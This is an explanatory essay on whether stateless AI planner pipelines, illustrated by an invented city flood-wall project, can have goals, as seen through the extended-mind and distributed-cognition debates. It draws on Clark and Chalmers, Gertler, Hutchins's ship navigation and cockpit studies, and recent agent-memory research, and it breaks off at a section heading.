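# Extended mind and distributed cognition applied to AI planners without memory

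## How an AI pipeline without memory can keep pursuing one purpose

The extended-mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can be part of a mind when they play the right role in guiding action. Distributed cognition, a related line of research, studies groups of people and their artifacts, such as a ship's navigation team with its charts and instruments, as single systems that compute and remember. Both took shape in the 1990s as accounts of human cognition. Engineers have since built AI systems that raise the same issue in an unusual form. These systems divide planning, evaluation and execution among programs that keep nothing from one run to the next. Such a system can still pursue one project for months, because each new run starts from the partly finished work. It looks as if the system is trying to finish the project, but the two traditions and their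 critics disagree about whether it literally is, and about what exactly would be doing the trying.

### What a language model keeps between calls

A stateless component is a model or program that keeps nothing from one run to the next except its fixed weights or code. Large language models, the text-producing neural networks inside most current AI agents, are stateless. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), represents such a model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Each call starts with no trace of the last, so the model can take account of an earlier answer only if the new prompt includes it. OpenAI's documentation likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". A chatbot seems to remember because software around the model sends it the conversation so far with every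 call. OpenAI can manage this history for developers, and by default it saves responses for 30 days, but it stores them outside the model.

Some of the information a model uses is in its weights, the numbers that training fixes. They hold general knowledge, such as the fact that a flood wall with a gap in it does not stop a flood, but nothing about recent events. Other information is in the context window, the text that the model can take into account in a single call. The window's size is limited. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 128,000 tokens (word fragments) for GPT-4o, now an old model, while a book of 500,000 words runs to about 670,000. As a model works through its window, it builds up a large internal state. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) explains that in an ordinary model with frozen weights, the system discards this state once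 the answer is complete.

Everything else has to be stored in outside files. According to *Memorix* (2026), an AI agent's files are typically rule files that the software loads before the agent starts, and material from earlier work, such as code patches, intermediate results and tool outputs, which later sessions frequently re-read.

Engineers can add memory to the model itself or improve the files it reads. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* proposes a memory bank that would carry information across sessions, and a model with such a bank would no longer count as stateless. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process named "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and tidies the memory stores that agents use.

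### The planning cycle

A model that only answers prompts does not pursue anything for long. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and tracks the task's progress. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the harness can use the same model in several roles, such as to generate a plan in one call and to evaluate one in another.

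These systems have three components: a planner, an evaluator and an executor. The planner reads the world state and proposes actions. The world state is everything outside the components that a later run can read, including records, markers and unfinished work. The evaluator scores the proposals, and the executor carries out the highest-scoring one, which changes the world state. One pass through these steps is a planning cycle, and the pipeline is the three components run repeatedly on the same part of the world. The components stop after each cycle, and the next cycle starts fresh ones. Eric Drexler's open agency model, a proposal for getting useful work out of AI by keeping such roles separate, has roughly this structure.

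Working systems come close to the scheme above. Anthropic describes a coding harness in which a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the software, and an evaluator clicks through the running program to look for faults. Unlike the evaluator in the scheme above, which judges proposals, this one judges finished work. The agents communicate by writing files that other agents read and reply to. In one run, the planner expanded a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a specification of 16 features spread over ten rounds of work.

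An earlier version of the same harness went further and cleared the context window between sessions, so that a fresh agent took over with only a handoff file describing the current state and next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window, and starting with a clear window fixed this. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session. Clearing the context between sessions is therefore a design choice that engineers adopt or drop as models change.

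The harness, the software that runs the model, can also rely on external memory. In the service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the harness holds nothing that must survive a crash. The event log is stored elsewhere, so when a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last entry. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that building a working long-running agent takes only an evening, a short script and one data file.

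### The flood wall

In all of these systems, someone or something has written down the work's purpose. The philosophical question is clearer when the purpose is unwritten, as in the invented example used from here on.

A city runs a fresh pipeline every Monday. The city gives it a survey of the site and asks only which works would be most useful this week, given the site as it stands. There are no minutes of earlier weeks and no master plan. A gap of 1,200 metres separates two stretches of high ground along the river. A wall across the gap would prevent flood damage worth 60 million euros, but it protects nothing until it spans the whole gap, because water would flow around the end. The crew can build 40 metres a week.

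In the first week the wall needs 30 weeks of work, so it promises 2 million euros for each week spent on it. The best rival project, new drains in another district, promises 1.8 million a week. The planner proposes the wall, the evaluator ranks it first, and the executor has 40 metres built. Twelve weeks later 480 metres are standing and 720 remain. Now the same 60 million costs only 18 more weeks, which comes to 3.3 million a week. In general, if V is the value of the closed wall, L its full length, x the length already standing and r the length the crew builds in a week, then each remaining week of work is worth

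V × r / (L − x)

and this figure climbs as x grows. Every new planner proposes to continue the wall. None of them remembers deciding on it.

The calculation ignores money already spent, so no planner is committing the sunk cost fallacy. The work continues because the rest of the job now costs little relative to what it will bring. Suppose a scheme worth 3 million a week turns up in week 13. If it had been available in week one, the city would never have started the wall, but by week 13 finishing the wall is the better choice. This wouldn't happen with every half-done job. If the crew had been resurfacing a road, where each finished metre is useful by itself, the next stretch would be worth about the same however much they had already done, and a slightly better offer would draw the crew away.

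The planner in the first week proposed a wall it could not finish, and 40 metres of wall are useless on their own. Its proposal made sense only if later planners continued the work. It had decent grounds to expect that, because each of them would face the same question with less wall left to build.

### Three carriers

A carrier is the part of the world state through which a purpose reaches the next cycle. In the flood wall case, the carrier is unfinished work, though the city could have used other carriers.

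The pipeline could have kept a file reading "close the river wall, full length 1,200 metres". A written goal like this means the next planner doesn't have to work out what to aim at, but it can also change the aim. When Anthropic tried its coding harness without the planner, the generator, given only the user's raw request, started building straight away and produced a program with fewer features. This is one developer's observation about one kind of task, but it suggests that a written purpose can differ in scope from one worked out on the spot, even when both start from the same request.

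The city could also have marked the remaining 720 metres with orange stakes. These would guide the next planner only if it knew that orange stakes mean "wall goes here", since the stakes themselves neither hold back water nor describe anything. Software agents often use markers like this. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, over nearly 2,000 sessions. An agent claimed a task by placing a text file in a folder named "current_tasks" and removed the file when it finished (InfoQ, 2026). This worked because every agent treated a file in that folder as a claim.

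Unfinished work needs no such agreement. In 1959 the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy for this effect in insects, in which the trace that one action leaves in the environment prompts the next action. Grassé watched termites repair a nest. According to Heylighen's *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (2016), they first dropped mud more or less at random, but each little heap drew more mud to the same place, until heaps became columns and columns met in arches. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) explains the specialist terms for the two ways a trace can work. In sematectonic stigmergy, the structure itself is the stimulus, as when a half-built column prompts termites to complete it. In marker-based stigmergy, a separate signal such as a scent trail carries the information.

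Real cases tend to mix the carriers. In *Traces of thinking*, Sims describes the termites responding to a scent on the pellets of building material, which makes the growing column a marker as well as a piece of unfinished work. Carlini's agents had the lock files and, when stuck on a bug, often kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks. No agent was in charge of the others, and each usually looked at the code and took up the "next most obvious" problem, as Carlini put it in a quote reported by InfoQ. The agents also had Carlini's instruction to build a compiler. The flood wall case is artificial because it removes these other carriers and leaves only the wall.

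### Storing a purpose and deriving it again

A file containing an order to finish the wall stores the purpose, but the wall's 480 metres of concrete hold no record that it is meant to keep a city dry. The planner concludes that it should finish the wall by combining the evidence of the concrete with what its weights contain about floods and the question the city asks every Monday. It derives the purpose afresh each time. Stakes are an intermediate case because they store an instruction to build in a certain place but not the reason for it.

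The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose the city builds a reservoir upstream and the flood risk disappears. The value V in the formula drops to almost zero, and a planner that sees only the wall has no reason to continue it. A planner that also has a written order faces a harder decision, because it must work out whether the order still stands. Suppose instead that the flood risk remains, but the city changes its Monday question to ask for the works that residents will notice soonest. The planner that sees only the wall again loses its reason to continue, even though the wall is unchanged.

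Derivation may give different results on different days. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) note in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that models left to themselves often work out long procedures anew each time, and the results vary. They also observe that coding agents that save their drafts and workspace can resume where they stopped without reconstructing the situation. In the flood wall case, the wall's growing margin over rival projects partly compensates for this variation. By week 20, a planner would have to misjudge the site badly to propose a different project.

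Some creatures that continue unfinished work hardly derive a purpose from it. A solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* (Heylighen, 2016) describes how the look of each stage triggers the next step, so the wasp needs no plan or memory. The stimulus for the first step is a round hole. When an experimenter made such a hole on top of a nearly complete funnel, the wasp followed the same fixed rule and built a second funnel on top of the first. A planner that reasons from flood damage can at least infer what a hole in the wall means for the city, though how much that should count is still an open question.

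### Who has the goal?

Engineers can work without settling these questions. Zhou and colleagues cite Andy Clark and David Chalmers, the philosophers who proposed the extended-mind thesis in 1998, for the practical lesson that where a designer draws the boundary between agent and environment affects how well the system performs. Zhou and colleagues do not commit to the thesis's stronger claims about what a mind is made of.

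Attributing a goal to a system means claiming that the system itself has that goal, and not only its parts or its users. Everyone can agree that the wall will probably get finished, and that each Monday's planner is, in some ordinary sense, trying to give the city a good proposal for that week. The dispute is over who or what, if anything, has the goal that spans the weeks, which is to complete the wall.

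A defender of the extended-mind thesis can say that the pipeline itself has the goal of completing the wall, and that the half-built wall is part of its mind, because the wall does for the next planner what a remembered intention does for a person. Researchers in distributed cognition would attribute the goal to a wider system, made up of the city's engineers, crews, maps and pipeline working together. Critics of both views hold that the wall is scaffolding, meaning outside structure that helps a thinker without being part of the thinker. On their view, each planner has at most a goal for its own week. Defenders of open agency designs attribute the goal to the people who set the tasks. They see the pipeline as a service the city uses, and completing the wall as the city's aim, if it is anyone's.

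## The view that the goal belongs to an extended mind

The case for counting a half-built wall as part of a mind draws on *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Clark and Chalmers first use the example of a video game to argue that thinking can include the use of objects outside the body, and then argue that some beliefs are partly outside it too. Near the end, they briefly suggest that a desire might be as well, and that the self extends along with the mind. The view that a pipeline has a goal of its own depends on these last two suggestions.

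### Tetris and the parity principle

In Tetris, shapes fall down a screen and the player turns each one to fit the gaps below. Clark and Chalmers imagine three ways of checking the fit. One player rotates the shape mentally. Another can press a button that rotates it on the screen. A third, in the future, has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. The first case is plainly thinking, and the implant seems to belong with it. But the implant and the button perform the same computation, so it looks arbitrary to count only the implant as thinking merely because it is inside the skull.

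Real Tetris players already use the button this way. Clark and Chalmers cite figures from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio (1994) showing that rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Kirsh and Maglio found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not only to place it once they know. They called a move that makes thinking easier an epistemic action. A pragmatic action changes the world because someone wants that change for its own sake. Clark and Chalmers give the example of putting cement into a hole in a dam.

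That example fits the flood wall poorly, because the crew pours concrete to hold back the river, not to remind next Monday's planner of anything. But the parity principle, which Clark and Chalmers draw from Tetris, concerns what a part of the world does, not why someone put it there. It holds that a process outside the head is cognitive if we would readily call it cognitive were it done in the head.

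The wall contributes a running figure for the length already built. To apply the parity principle, imagine that the planner kept this figure in an internal memory instead. Few people would hesitate to call it part of the planner's thinking. Parity therefore supports the defender, but only in treating the wall as a record of progress. A planner could have that record without aiming to finish anything, just as a retired engineer can know exactly how much of a bridge is missing without intending to build the rest.

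In *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, Wheeler (2011) considers a sceptic who notes that people recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, while all the entries in a notebook are equally easy to retrieve. If external resources had to match such details of human memory, notebooks and walls would both fail. Wheeler replies that the parity principle demands only equal treatment, and that the standard should come from a scientific theory of what makes anything cognitive, wherever it is. Clark would rather rely on our rough everyday sense of what counts as thinking, but Wheeler objects that this sense already assumes that thinking happens inside the skin. Wheeler does not supply the theory in that paper, which matters more for pipelines than for people because hardly anyone has settled intuitions about where a pipeline's thinking stops.

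### Otto's notebook

A critic could accept all this about processes and still hold that beliefs are only in the head. Clark and Chalmers therefore give the example of two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to record what he learns. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

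Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind. This is a standing belief, as opposed to an occurrent one, which a person is thinking of at the moment. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, too, had the standing belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. Critics object that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and learned the street when he looked. Clark calls this objection the "Otto 2-step" in *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, and reports that it is still the most common response. But nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory held the address and then consulted it. Clark and Chalmers regard the extra belief about the notebook as "one step too many", because Otto uses his notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory.

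Clark and Chalmers add the case of Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down the museum's address as 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. On their view, the two men believe different things even before they look up the address, because their notebooks differ.

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, points out that by the time the two men set off, their thoughts differ: Otto has read and now thinks "53rd", while Twin Otto thinks "51st". Had Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would have walked the same way as Otto. The notebook affects behaviour only through these occurrent thoughts. In *Overextending the mind?*, Gertler (2007) concludes that the notebook is on a par with stored memory, but that neither is part of the mind, which includes only what a person is currently thinking or experiencing.

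Gertler's position implies that the flood wall pipeline has no goal on a Thursday, because no component is running and so the pipeline has no occurrent states. But it also implies that Inga's belief about the museum is, strictly speaking, not part of her mind whenever she isn't thinking about it, and most people would rather count standing beliefs as part of the mind. Farkas's *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* separates the claim that the physical basis of the mind can lie outside the body from a claim about what standing states are. The flood wall case depends on the second claim, since a goal that lasts from one Monday to the next could only be a standing state.

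The wall example has a parallel to Twin Otto. Suppose two cities on identical rivers run the same model with the same code and the same Monday question. One city has 480 metres of wall, and the other has a half-dug flood channel. The first city's pipeline proposes more wall and the second's proposes more channel, and the only difference between them is what is already on the ground. A defender can say that the pipelines have different goals and that the difference lies outside their components. But Otto and Twin Otto have the same goal, to get to the museum, and differ in where they believe it is. The two pipelines could equally have the same goal, to propose the most useful works for the week, and differ only in the facts they face.

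### Four conditions and three carriers

Clark and Chalmers do not count every useful object as part of someone's mind. They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

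The more of these features a case lacks, the less clear it becomes, and it may have no definite answer. Philosophers are still revising the list. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes adding maintainability. The word "consciously" in the fourth condition would rule out most software from the start, so reading the condition as requiring a considered decision is a fairer test of the pipeline.

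The wall meets the condition of constant use. Otto is without his notebook when he showers, but the pipeline always surveys the wall before it plans. Stakes also meet the condition if the surveyor records them, and a written order meets it only if something makes the planner read it. Mainen's *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a language model with an indexed file store as an extended cognitive system, but only when the model consults the store, not when it skips the store because it already has an answer.

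Models underuse their notes. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, had agents help a traveller plan a trip while the software hid all but the last four messages. The agents saved up to 17 notes but read them only once per conversation, through a tool that returned eight at a time. Whenever an agent failed to list one of the traveller's five requirements, the requirement was in its saved notes but not among those the tool had returned.

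A written order does well on easy availability, and so do stakes if the planner knows the convention. The wall is less certain because the planner has to infer the purpose from it. Clark and Chalmers describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They think she still believes whatever she can retrieve, but they would hesitate if she had to struggle and got mixed results. A current model would quickly infer the purpose of a wall that stops halfway across a gap, so the wall probably meets the condition. A row of foundations that could support either a pumping station or a footbridge might not, since successive planners could reach different conclusions about its purpose.

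Automatic endorsement is harder to satisfy. Parsell (2006) considers it the most important condition for his purposes, because endorsing a source by default gives it the same standing as an inner one. Clark writes that retrieved information "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny". If Otto noticed someone tampering with his notebook and began to double-check it, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. The pipeline's evaluator only scrutinises, and work on the wall continues only while the evaluator keeps ranking it first.

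A defender can reply that Clark has a different sort of doubt in mind, the kind Otto would have if he worried that an entry was false. The evaluator takes the 480 metres as given and scores whether building the rest is worthwhile. People also reconsider their plans without distrusting their memories, as Inga would if she recalled that she meant to see the exhibition and decided to stay at home. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the condition holds for a belief about the wall, which the pipeline accepts automatically. The defender also needs the condition to hold for the goal of finishing the wall, where it is at best weak because the pipeline reconsiders that goal every week.

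How weak it is depends on the design. The city could tell the evaluator to leave a project alone unless something relevant had changed, which is roughly how people treat most of their plans. It could also keep a written order and add code that rejects every other proposal until the order is complete. Khan and Lipizzi argue that endorsement generally depends on this sort of wiring and not on the store. In another of their tests, code compared each action an agent chose with a record of past actions and blocked repeats, whatever the model had decided. A pipeline with equally strict wiring would meet the third condition for its written order, but it would also keep building the wall after the new reservoir upstream had made it useless.

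The wall differs most from the other carriers in past endorsement. Someone decided on the written order before writing it down, and someone decided where the stakes should go. The first week's evaluator did approve the wall, in a sense, by ranking it first, but later planners don't depend on that approval. If the 480 metres were an old railway embankment that happened to follow the right line, each planner would propose extending it for the same reasons, even though nobody had ever endorsed the purpose.

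Clark and Chalmers call the fourth condition arguable, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception, and they suggest in a footnote that one could drop it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) offers some support for dropping it, with evidence that traces an agent leaves unintentionally can serve as its memory. But a defender who drops the condition has to explain why the embankment belongs to the pipeline's mind and the high ground at either end of the gap does not, since the planners rely on both.

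### Whether the world has to answer quickly

Khan and Lipizzi interpret this test's requirement of constant and easy access as an engineering limit on delay. A memory store within the agent's program responds in about 100 microseconds. One on a distant server takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times longer, and a single reasoning step by a language model takes about a second. On their account, an outside store can count as part of an agent's working memory if using it takes little time compared with a reasoning step, and it does count if the software is also set up to consult it.

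Suppose memory may take up at most a share β of the total running time. If a reasoning step takes r seconds and a lookup takes c seconds, the agent can afford

β / (1 − β) × r / c

lookups per step. With a 10% share, a one-second step and a fully local system that takes about 117 microseconds per lookup, this comes to roughly 950 lookups. A system that relies on the network both to prepare the query and to search the store takes about 312 milliseconds. It can afford 0.36 lookups, which means that the agent cannot check its memory at every step.

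Delay can change what an agent does as well as how long it takes. In the test with the blocking code, two small GPT-5 models sorted 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded repeats. The code allowed up to 100 milliseconds per turn for lookups. With the fast store, the agents reinvestigated none of the 12 repeats. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, no lookup fit within the limit, and the agents reinvestigated 7.2 repeats on average.

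A goal that the planner reads once per cycle can be retrieved much more slowly than this. The threshold depends on the length of a step, and a planning cycle is a very long step. If Monday's planner reasons for an hour, the same formula allows more than 3,600 lookups at 110 milliseconds each, and the planner needs only one. Khan and Lipizzi accept that a slow store could be working memory for a slow enough thinker. They class Otto's notebook, which takes seconds to consult, as long-term memory, and the wall would also count as long-term memory.

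Their alert test also included agents that received the whole record at the start of each turn and made no further checks. These agents reinvestigated only about half an alert on average, close to the result with the fast store. The remaining errors seem to have come from repeats that arrived within a single turn, after the agent had received its record. For a standing goal, the interval between readings matters more than the speed of each one. In the city example, if the reservoir opens on a Tuesday, the crew keeps pouring concrete until the next Monday's survey, and loading that survey faster would not help.

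### The belief is in the notebook and the desire is in the head

In Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto's notebook holds the museum's address, while his desire to visit the museum stays in his head. AI researchers who have borrowed the example also mostly use it for memory. Van Duijn and colleagues, for instance, compare the notebook to the logs and facts that an agent's harness stores. The pipeline would need more than extended memory, because its aim is what supposedly lasts from week to week.

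Clark and Chalmers make one remark about desires, in brackets, and don't develop it. They suggest that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might act as a store of a customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, and that "this might even be construed as a case of extended desire". But the waiter's knowledge could be information about a desire without being one. The customer arrives hungry and the waiter knows that she likes the lamb, but that knowledge would work as a desire only if it helped to motivate her. The case gets closer if she has forgotten all her preferences and orders lamb only because the waiter remembers it, but even then the wish for dinner is her own.

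The idea of extended desire suits language models better than people, because a model's aims so often arrive as text. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses software agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each with a language model and a file of memories in ordinary English. It argues that the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its file of the form "You desire that…". One agent's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software passed this goal to the model along with a summary of recent events, and the agent went round the town inviting residents and asking what they would like to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is enough for the agent to have a desire on two popular theories, one that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were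 true, and another that an agent has whatever desires make the best sense of its behaviour.

A written order to close the river wall could work in the same way. Someone might object that the model has only a general disposition to follow instructions, fixed in its weights, and a belief about what the file says. This objection repeats the Otto 2-step with an aim in place of an address, so anyone who rejects it for Otto would need a reason to accept it for the model.

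This argument is much weaker for the bare wall, which contains no sentence about what the pipeline desires and which no software passes to the planner as a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that without the party goal there would be little to unify the agent's many conversations, or to explain why the party gradually took shape. In the flood wall case, the Monday question and the falling cost of the remaining work provide the unity instead. If a scheme worth 4 million euros a week turned up in week 13, when the wall is worth 3.3 million, the pipeline would switch to it at once. A person with the goal of finishing the wall might switch too, but would be giving up that goal. As far as the pipeline's behaviour shows, the wall only gives each planner information that serves a goal it already has, as the address does for Otto, who already wants to get somewhere.

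Even if the wall settles what the goal is, as a defender might still claim, it does not follow that the wall is part of the planner's mind. Wheeler discusses a similar example, in which an architect intends a building to have a detailed structure that only the drawings contain. The drawings may fix what the architect intends, but that does not make them part of the architect's mind. Wheeler remarks that if a protester had stolen the plans for Terminal 5 at Heathrow, people would not have reacted as though part of the architect Richard Rogers' mind were missing. Similarly, a planner could intend to finish this particular wall, along this line and at this height, with the existing concrete settling the details. The intention could still be entirely the planner's own, and it could end when the planner stops running.

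### Who or what the wall would extend

Even if the city solves these problems by keeping a written order that the software enforces and that works as a desire, the extended mind still needs an owner. Otto existed before his notebook, and the thesis extends his mind to include it. Clark also discusses Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses notes, photographs and tattoos to hunt his wife's killer. Leonard is about as close as a human being comes to the pipeline, but he has one body throughout and still remembers his wife, whereas no component of the pipeline outlasts its cycle.

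Clark and Chalmers end by arguing that Otto himself is an extended system, because his standing beliefs are part of who he is and some of them are in the notebook. They say that anyone who consistently resists this conclusion would have to shrink the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states" and put its continuity at risk. This argument might seem to help a defender of the pipeline, who can say that a continuing agent has to include the order and the wall because without them only a series of unconnected Mondays remains.

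The argument works for Otto because everyone already agrees that he is one person from week to week, so a theory that divides him into several people has gone wrong. There is no such agreement that the pipeline is a single agent, which is what the defender is trying to show. A critic can agree that without the wall there would be only a series of separate planners, and still deny that adding the wall makes them one agent.

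Gertler's answer to the closing argument is useful even to people who reject the rest of the view. Cars from one factory form a unified group because they have a common source, although the factory is not one of the cars. A person's thoughts can likewise belong together because one lasting organism produces them, even if its stored states are not part of the mind. The same could be true of the Mondays. The same weights, question and site produce the proposals, which is enough to explain why they fit together without a self that lasts from one Monday to the next.

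The weights stay the same from week to week, but they cannot be the lasting core that makes this pipeline one particular agent, because other cities may be running the same weights on other rivers. The pipeline's work also doesn't depend closely on them. If the city switched to another company's model in week 15, the new planner would probably finish the wall for the same reasons. If someone replaced everything about Otto except his notebook, the result would be a different person with Otto's notebook.

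The pipeline's lack of a central decision-maker is less of a problem. Some critics exclude the notebook because the brain always makes the final decision. Clark replies that the same reasoning, applied inside the head, might leave nothing of the mind but the frontal lobes. Stored memories don't make decisions either, yet they are still part of a person. By that standard, the pipeline could have a mind even though no single component controls it, but it still has no lasting agent to which the stored material could belong.

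Even if the goal belonged to an extended mind, it would be unclear which one. Gertler imagines Otto and a twin brother, Ingo, sharing one notebook and trusting each other's entries, so that the same stored beliefs would be part of two minds. Clark does not object to shared access, and thinks it only a contingent fact that people cannot tap into one another's memories. Such sharing is unusual among humans but common in software. Carlini's 16 compiler-writing agents, for example, all used the same folder of tasks. If a regional water authority ran its own pipeline on the city's survey, the wall would be a goal of two minds, neither of which has a component that lasts the week.

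Clark's recent work on AI avoids this difficulty by keeping people in the system. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) says that building hybrid thinking systems out of ourselves and our tools is part of human nature. In such a system, a person can supply the lasting core. The engineers who read the flood wall proposals and the city officials who pay for the concrete could do this, but the goal would then belong to a system that includes them, and the pipeline would be only one part of it.

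## The view that the goal belongs to a distributed system of people and artifacts

The extended-mind thesis is about how far the mind of a particular thinker, such as Otto, extends, so it is awkward to apply to a pipeline with no lasting thinker at its centre. Research on distributed cognition starts instead from a job, such as bringing a ship into harbour, and examines everything that takes part in it. On this view, the goal of finishing the river wall could belong to a system that includes the pipeline and the city's officials, surveyors and building crews. The system could keep that goal even if the planner forgot everything between Mondays.

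### The team as the unit of study

The best-known work in this tradition studied navigation on the bridges of US Navy ships. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins (1995) writes that he went to sea to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after the first study period that much of the thinking took place across the team.

Cognitive scientists usually explain what people do by asking how their minds represent and transform information. Hutchins asks the same about a whole team and its instruments. He treats computation as the movement of information from one medium to another, such as from a dial into speech and then onto paper. An observer can record most of these steps directly, whereas a psychologist has to infer what happens inside a head. Hutchins makes no special claim about the computations inside individuals, except that they are part of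 the larger computation.

In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) count things as parts of such a system if they function together in one cognitive process, wherever they are. The process can include handling objects and talking to colleagues. It can also extend over time, when the products of earlier events change the nature of later ones.

Hollan and colleagues describe how the past can enter into a cognitive process, but that is not enough to show that the process has a goal. The flood wall fits this description well, since each week's concrete changes the next week's plan, but so does a path across a field, where every walker flattens the grass and makes the route easier for the next.

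### Fixing a ship's position

Hutchins's main example is a Navy helicopter carrier, given the false name USS Palau, in San Diego harbour. In open water one person can usually do the navigation alone. Near land the work can be too much for one person, so a team of up to ten takes over and fixes the ship's position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, set out the steps:

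1. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, look at three landmarks through a sight called an alidade. It shows the direction of each landmark, its bearing, on a scale linked to the ship's gyrocompass.
2. The observers report the bearings over an intercom.
3. A recorder on the bridge writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter uses a hoey, a plotting arm with a protractor, to draw each bearing as a line on the chart.
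5. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, which shows where the ship is.

Two lines would be enough to give a position. Seifert and Hutchins's *Learning from Error* points out that the third provides a check, because a mistake in any bearing makes the triangle formed by the lines bigger. For a landmark two kilometres away, a one-degree error shifts the line by about 35 metres.

Nobody follows the whole process at once. An observer has to find the landmark, read the scale and speak at the right moment, but can treat the bearing as a string of three digits. The plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction. The position results from everyone's work and first appears on the chart.

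Whenever a naval ship is under way, someone plots its past and projected movements on a chart, even as sailors leave the navigation team and others replace them. Like the half-built wall, the chart holds a record that nobody has to remember, and each new fix adds to it. The team's work supports the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movement, so the team can be a single computing system and still get its destination from someone else.

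The French sociologist Bruno Latour, who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, quotes a passage that deals with goals more directly. In it, Hutchins suggests that when a problem has nested goals, a social hierarchy can divide attention among them. A captain can think about entering the harbour while the navigator thinks about the ship's position and an observer thinks about one lighthouse. The lighthouse matters only because of the harbour, but the observer can do the job without thinking about the harbour.

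A defender of the distributed view could describe the flood wall in the same way, with each week's 40 metres as a small goal inside the large one. But on the ship, someone attends to the large goal while the others attend to their smaller ones, whereas in the flood wall case no component attends to anything beyond the current week.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applies the same method to the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner, drawing on more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit. A wing designed for fast flight gives too little lift to hold an airliner up at low speed, so as the plane slows to land, the pilots extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and back edges of the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. If the pilots extend the slats and flaps too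 late, they risk a stall, a sudden loss of lift, and if they extend them too early, the fast air strains the surfaces.

The crew prepares about 25 to 30 minutes before landing. In Hutchins's example, a display gives the plane's weight as 121,600 pounds. The pilot who isn't flying opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds, props it where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides four markers, called speed bugs, into place around the edge of an airspeed dial.

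| Bug, in knots | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 227 | Minimum speed with slats and flaps in |
| 177 | Minimum speed with slats out and flaps in |
| 152 | Minimum speed with slats out and flaps at 15 degrees |
| 128 | Landing speed with slats out and flaps at 40 degrees |

After that, the pilots can mostly ignore the numbers. When the needle nears the bug at 227, the pilot flying calls for the slats and the other pilot moves the handle. The pilot only has to see that the needle is close to a bug, rather than remember a speed, read the dial and compare the two. The pilots still have to remember which setting goes with which bug, because the dial doesn't show it.

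Hutchins argues that the bugs let a pilot do the job with less memory. He objects to other researchers' description of them as a memory aid, because they do nothing to improve the pilot's own memory. A larger system, which includes the pilots, the card and the dials, does the remembering. Hutchins calls this the cockpit's memory because the crew creates a representation inside the system, which saves it and uses it to organise later activity.

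The history of cockpit design gives some support to this view. According to Hollan and colleagues, when manufacturers replaced the round dial with a digital strip, they inadvertently removed the features that pilots had been using. The Boeing 737-700 went back to a copy of the old dial, drawn on a screen. Designers who thought the dial was there to display a number had missed much of what it did. This is good evidence for studying the whole cockpit, but it doesn't settle whether the cockpit literally remembers anything, because someone who considered the dial an excellent aid to the pilots could also have warned the designers against removing those features.

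The city and its pipeline together have a memory of the wall's current length under Hutchins's definition, because a surveyor measures the site, the system stores the figure of 480 metres, and the planner uses it. On the distributed view, this conclusion doesn't require showing that the planner has a mind or that the wall is part of it, but it establishes only that the system has a memory of progress, not that it has a goal.

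### A target on the dial

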